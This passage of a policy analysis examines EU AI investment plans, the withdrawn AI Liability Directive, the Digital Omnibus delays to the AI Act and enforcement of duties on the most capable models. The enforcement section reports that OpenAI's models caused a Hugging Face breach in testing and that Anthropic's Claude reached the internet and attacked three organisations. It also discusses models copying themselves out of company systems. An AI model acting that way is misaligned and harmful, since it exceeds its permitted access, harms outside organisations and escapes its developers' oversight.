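Neither plan has a section on severe risks from advanced models, which the Commission left to the AI Act. The AI Continent plan forecast a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and the Commission treated this as a reason to build more computing power. The Council of the EU reasoned similarly in the gigafactory regulation, but its forecast was more cautious, describing AI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks".

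### InvestAI and American spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October, or roughly €650 billion at the summer exchange rate of about $1.14 to the euro. The investors' €150 billion covered five years. If InvestAI raised its full €200 billion and spread it evenly over the same period, it would come to €40 billion a year, about a sixteenth of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. At that rate, the companies would spend InvestAI's total in less than four months and the €30 billion for the gigafactories in about two and a half weeks.

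This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the companies' figures include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of the data centres they are paying for are in Europe. But even if only half the money went to AI, the companies would still be spending about eight times as much per year as InvestAI.

### The Dublin summit and the call for €500 billion

Mensch and Hinton took part in the Dublin summit on 13 November 2026, as Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) confirms. On her way in, von der Leyen said the leaders had to discuss both the risk of AI getting out of control and its opportunities, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). Hinton spoke to the leaders about safety. The meeting was informal, and B.T. had expected no formal decisions. The leaders are due to return to AI in February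 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026).

After the meeting, von der Leyen said Europe needed "massive investments", which the Commission estimated at €500 billion or more. The money would pay for computing power and for developing Europe's own leading models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). She expected it to come from private investors and the next EU budget, and promised a proposal for financing technological sovereignty. Macron wanted more public and private orders to go to European technology companies so they could grow at home.

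The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has yet promised to provide it. Von der Leyen returned to the figure on 30 November, when Jim Hagemann Snabe, a technology businessman and her special envoy for industrial AI, presented his recommendations. Most of the money would be private, and it would also have to cover raw materials for chips and a great deal of energy, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). The EU aims to triple Europe's share of global AI computing power to 15% by 2030. Von der Leyen called Snabe's recommendations concrete and forward-looking, according to Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026).

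A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same 15% target in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). The target is very ambitious because the rest of the world is also adding computing power. If the world's AI computing power quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need twelve times what it has now to reach 15%. All seven gigafactories together would only somewhat more than double the EU's AI computing power, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*.

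Snabe thought Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period would end before most of the gigafactories opened. But he also argued that the society best at using AI would win, wherever the most powerful AI came from. Companies can start using AI before the new data centres open, as long as they can buy computing power and models from abroad.

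### Demand and dependence

Open Future doubts that European customers will want enough computing time to make the gigafactories profitable. Public purchases cover only part of the capacity, so bidders must show they can sell the rest, for example with letters of intent from customers. The tender rules allow hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, to be anchor customers, and exempt some of their services from the sites' sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU could therefore end up supporting sites that depend on the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

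EuroHPC JU's rules require a site that relies on a few large customers to have a "time-bound strategy" for finding others in Europe. Whether that works depends on what European companies need. Overall demand for computing power will probably be high, given how much American companies are spending on it. It is less clear that many European developers will train models large enough to need 100,000 chips, although operators could also use the sites to run existing models.

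The gigafactories will still use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure them (european.cloud, 2026). Virkkunen defended the scheme by calling large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In a June report to the Parliament, the Commission had warned that reliance on foreign cloud companies could expose data and interrupt services. The report listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of which are American.

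Virkkunen's case is reasonable, even with American chips. If Washington restricted exports, chips already in a European data centre would normally keep working until they needed replacing. The June order to Anthropic, by contrast, cut off its models immediately. But computing power protects European users only if they also have a good model to run on it, and McNeil notes that Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

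Two Danish professors disagreed about whether Europe should try to build such models. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School told the news agency Ritzau that he was relieved when von der Leyen seemed to leave the race in September. He thought competing would be extremely expensive and that Europe would lose. He considered it cheaper and easier to adapt models that American companies had already paid to develop, though he accepted that this carried a risk of dependence.

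Thomas Bolander of the Technical University of Denmark thought it dangerous for Europe not to control the whole chain, and was surprised by the claim that it makes no sense for Europe to develop its own models. He expected many algorithmic breakthroughs, which could lead to stronger models that use less energy. Such breakthroughs might let Europe build good models with less computing power than the leaders use today, though the leaders could also use them to move further ahead.

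## The rules withdrawn, delayed and kept

On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris, her Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on compensation for harm from AI. In 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. It barely changed the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which are the rules most closely related to the 2023 extinction warning. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

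### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI systems. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This can be very hard with AI, because the claimant rarely knows how the system reached its result and the company holds the records. The directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove and let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

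Suppose a bank's scoring software wrongly rates a woman as a bad risk because its maker trained it on faulty data. The bank refuses her a loan, and she loses the deposit on a flat. Under the directive, she could have asked a court to order the maker to disclose its data records. If these showed that the maker had broken the AI Act's rules on data quality, the court could have presumed that the faulty data led to the wrong score, and the maker would have had to prove otherwise. Without the directive, she must prove that link herself under national law, perhaps without seeing the records.

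The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, would not help her much. It covers software but compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss.

The Commission listed the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in an annex to its 2025 work programme. It adopted the programme on the day of the Paris speech and presented it to the Parliament the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason and left open whether it would propose something else.

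The withdrawal looked like a concession to Washington because Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris the same day. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but says the directive's prospects were already poor. National governments had shown little interest in it, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file records that the internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary.

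The Commission's reason was not entirely convincing. It had updated the proposal to fit the AI Act as recently as July 2024, and Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, wanted to keep working on it. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator and a member of von der Leyen's own party, had started work on the file only that month. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Euronews reported. He also rejected the argument that the AI Act had made the directive unnecessary. He was at least partly right, because the AI Act sets rules for companies to prevent harm but gives victims no right to compensation.

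In April 2025, BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, and other organisations asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules. Some member states also resisted the withdrawal, but the Commission confirmed it in July and made it official in October.

### From refusing a pause to proposing one

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked von der Leyen to pause the AI Act for two years. They wrote through the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind most of InvestAI's €200 billion. They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models that were due to take effect that August. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period. A month earlier, Virkkunen had declined to rule out postponing parts of the law if the technical standards were late.

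The lack of finished standards became the main argument for delay. The AI Act requires, for example, that a hiring system be accurate and that its maker use suitable data, but it does not specify how to measure either. Standards would turn these requirements into procedures, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025, but the European standards bodies were far from finished. Many governments had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

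On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it linked in the explanatory memorandum to its programme for strengthening competitiveness and reducing the regulatory burden. The high-risk duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or at the latest in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had refused a pause four months earlier, but it now proposed one for high-risk systems, though not for general-purpose models.

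The Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement. MEPs wanted fixed dates and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

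### What the omnibus changed

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates match the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal, so companies got certainty as well as the longest delay on offer.

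Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. Under the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The original AI Act contained a similar exemption, but the later start date lets more systems qualify. A company that launches a hiring program in mid-2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

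Other changes reduced companies' duties. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Firms with up to about 750 employees get some of the concessions the AI Act gave smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation. AI in machinery falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. Features that only assist users or improve performance no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger people.

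The omnibus also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system. The AI Act had allowed this only for high-risk systems. A company may need such data to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, but the change also lets more companies handle it.

The Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals to loosen the rules. One would have let companies avoid registering a system used in a sensitive area if they judged it not to be high-risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, negotiators dropped this proposal but reduced the information that companies must supply. Registration gives regulators a way to find companies that have wrongly exempted themselves from the duties for high-risk systems.

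The nudification ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, made the AI Act stricter. MEPs pushed for it after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, created sexualised images of real people. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell systems designed to produce such content, or systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. A general image generator can stay on the market if its maker takes reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

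### The vote

The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists the votes by political group.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
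| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. They wanted to loosen the AI Act further, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, so the abstentions were mostly not a defence of the original law. Speakers from the Greens and The Left complained that the EU had given in to blackmail, but most Greens voted for the text. Only seven of the 73 French members who voted supported the text. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, breaking with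 most of their groups.

The Parliament's two lead negotiators described the result differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of von der Leyen's political group, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the omnibus extended some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's account is closer to the text, because most of the law stayed in place and much of it applied from August 2026.

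### The duties for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The model's maker must then test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks. The maker must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks the law covers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

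A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Bengio, who had signed the 2023 warning, was one of the experts who drafted it. Companies that sign must decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable, evaluate their models before release, and usually bring in outside evaluators. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Meta still has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

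The duties on AI model makers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its maker to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. It cannot stop an American company from training a model in the United States, but it can keep that model out of the EU. It can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is a separate offence, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

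The omnibus hardly touched this part of the law. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice for the whole EU, and instead publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate. This is a small loss at most, since approval would not have given companies a legal presumption of compliance. The omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole charge of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model. The office can inspect the maker's premises in the EU.

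The rules closest to the 2023 warning were therefore not weakened in any important way. Industry had asked the Commission to pause them, but the Commission did not do so. The high-risk duties that the EU postponed mostly concern product safety and decisions about individuals. One exception is the duties for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies, where a serious failure could harm many people at once.

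### The first test of enforcement

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect. OpenAI had confirmed that its models caused the Hugging Face breach during testing, and Anthropic said that in its own tests Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the Commission's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

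Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisation based in the EU.

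The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Act gives this view some support, since it requires makers of the most capable models to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. The code that both companies signed also calls for safeguards against models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Commission's case is stronger if the models involved were already on sale in Europe than if they were unreleased.

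If the lawyers are right, the AI Act has a gap in its coverage of escaped agents, one of the dangers von der Leyen stressed in September 2026. The gap dates from the original law, and the omnibus did not close it.

The Commission also has practical reasons for caution. The AI Office is short of staff and has to compete for experts with the companies it supervises, although a panel of 60 independent scientists supports it. The Commission also risks American retaliation. Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different digital law, and McNamara told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business too.

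### The dispute over the changes

The best argument for the delay is that the high-risk duties would have started before companies had a reliable way to meet them. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to guess what a standard will require, and pay them again if the guess is wrong. A start-up with ten employees may leave the product unfinished or launch it elsewhere. Without national authorities in place, many companies would also have paid to comply while nobody checked whether their competitors had complied.

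This is a good argument for a short delay, but not for exempting systems launched during the delay after it ends. The Parliament and the Council could have required those systems to comply within a year or two of the new date. The late standards also do not justify softening the duty on staff training, which had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on them.

Civil society groups see the delay and the withdrawn directive as part of one rollback of rights. In the loan example, the directive would have let the woman rely on the maker's breach of the AI Act's data rules, but those rules will not apply until December 2027. She has therefore lost, at least for now, both the rules that might have prevented the error and the easier route to compensation.

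Corporate Europe Observatory argued in January 2026 that big technology companies had shaped the Commission's digital omnibus proposals, after comparing the proposals with the companies' lobbying demands. The match shows that the companies got much of what they wanted, but not that their lobbying was the reason, because European manufacturers, several governments and Draghi had asked for similar things. The charge also fits the Commission's proposal better than the final law, which kept the registration requirement and added a ban on nudification.

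The group's Bram Vranken said von der Leyen's September 2026 praise of guardrails contradicted the omnibus. She had called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place", Soares and Jahangir reported. She was talking about advanced models, and the guardrails for those remained. But in 2023 she had presented the whole act as Europe's guardrails, including the protections for job applicants and borrowers that her Commission later proposed to delay. Vranken's criticism is fair if she still meant the whole act.

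People also disagree about what the AI Office should do with its new powers. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the office must not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Voss hoped it would avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. With so few staff, the office may have to choose, and the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to put the most capable models first. Biased hiring systems also do harm, but national authorities can deal with most of them, whereas only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

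AI safety advocates have less reason to object to the omnibus, since their main concern is frontier models. They worry more about requirements the AI Act never contained. A company must assess its model and notify the Commission, but it does not need permission to release it. The law also does not require the independent testing that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and von der Leyen have both called for. The Parliament approved the omnibus the day after her appeal to the G7, without adding a requirement for such testing.
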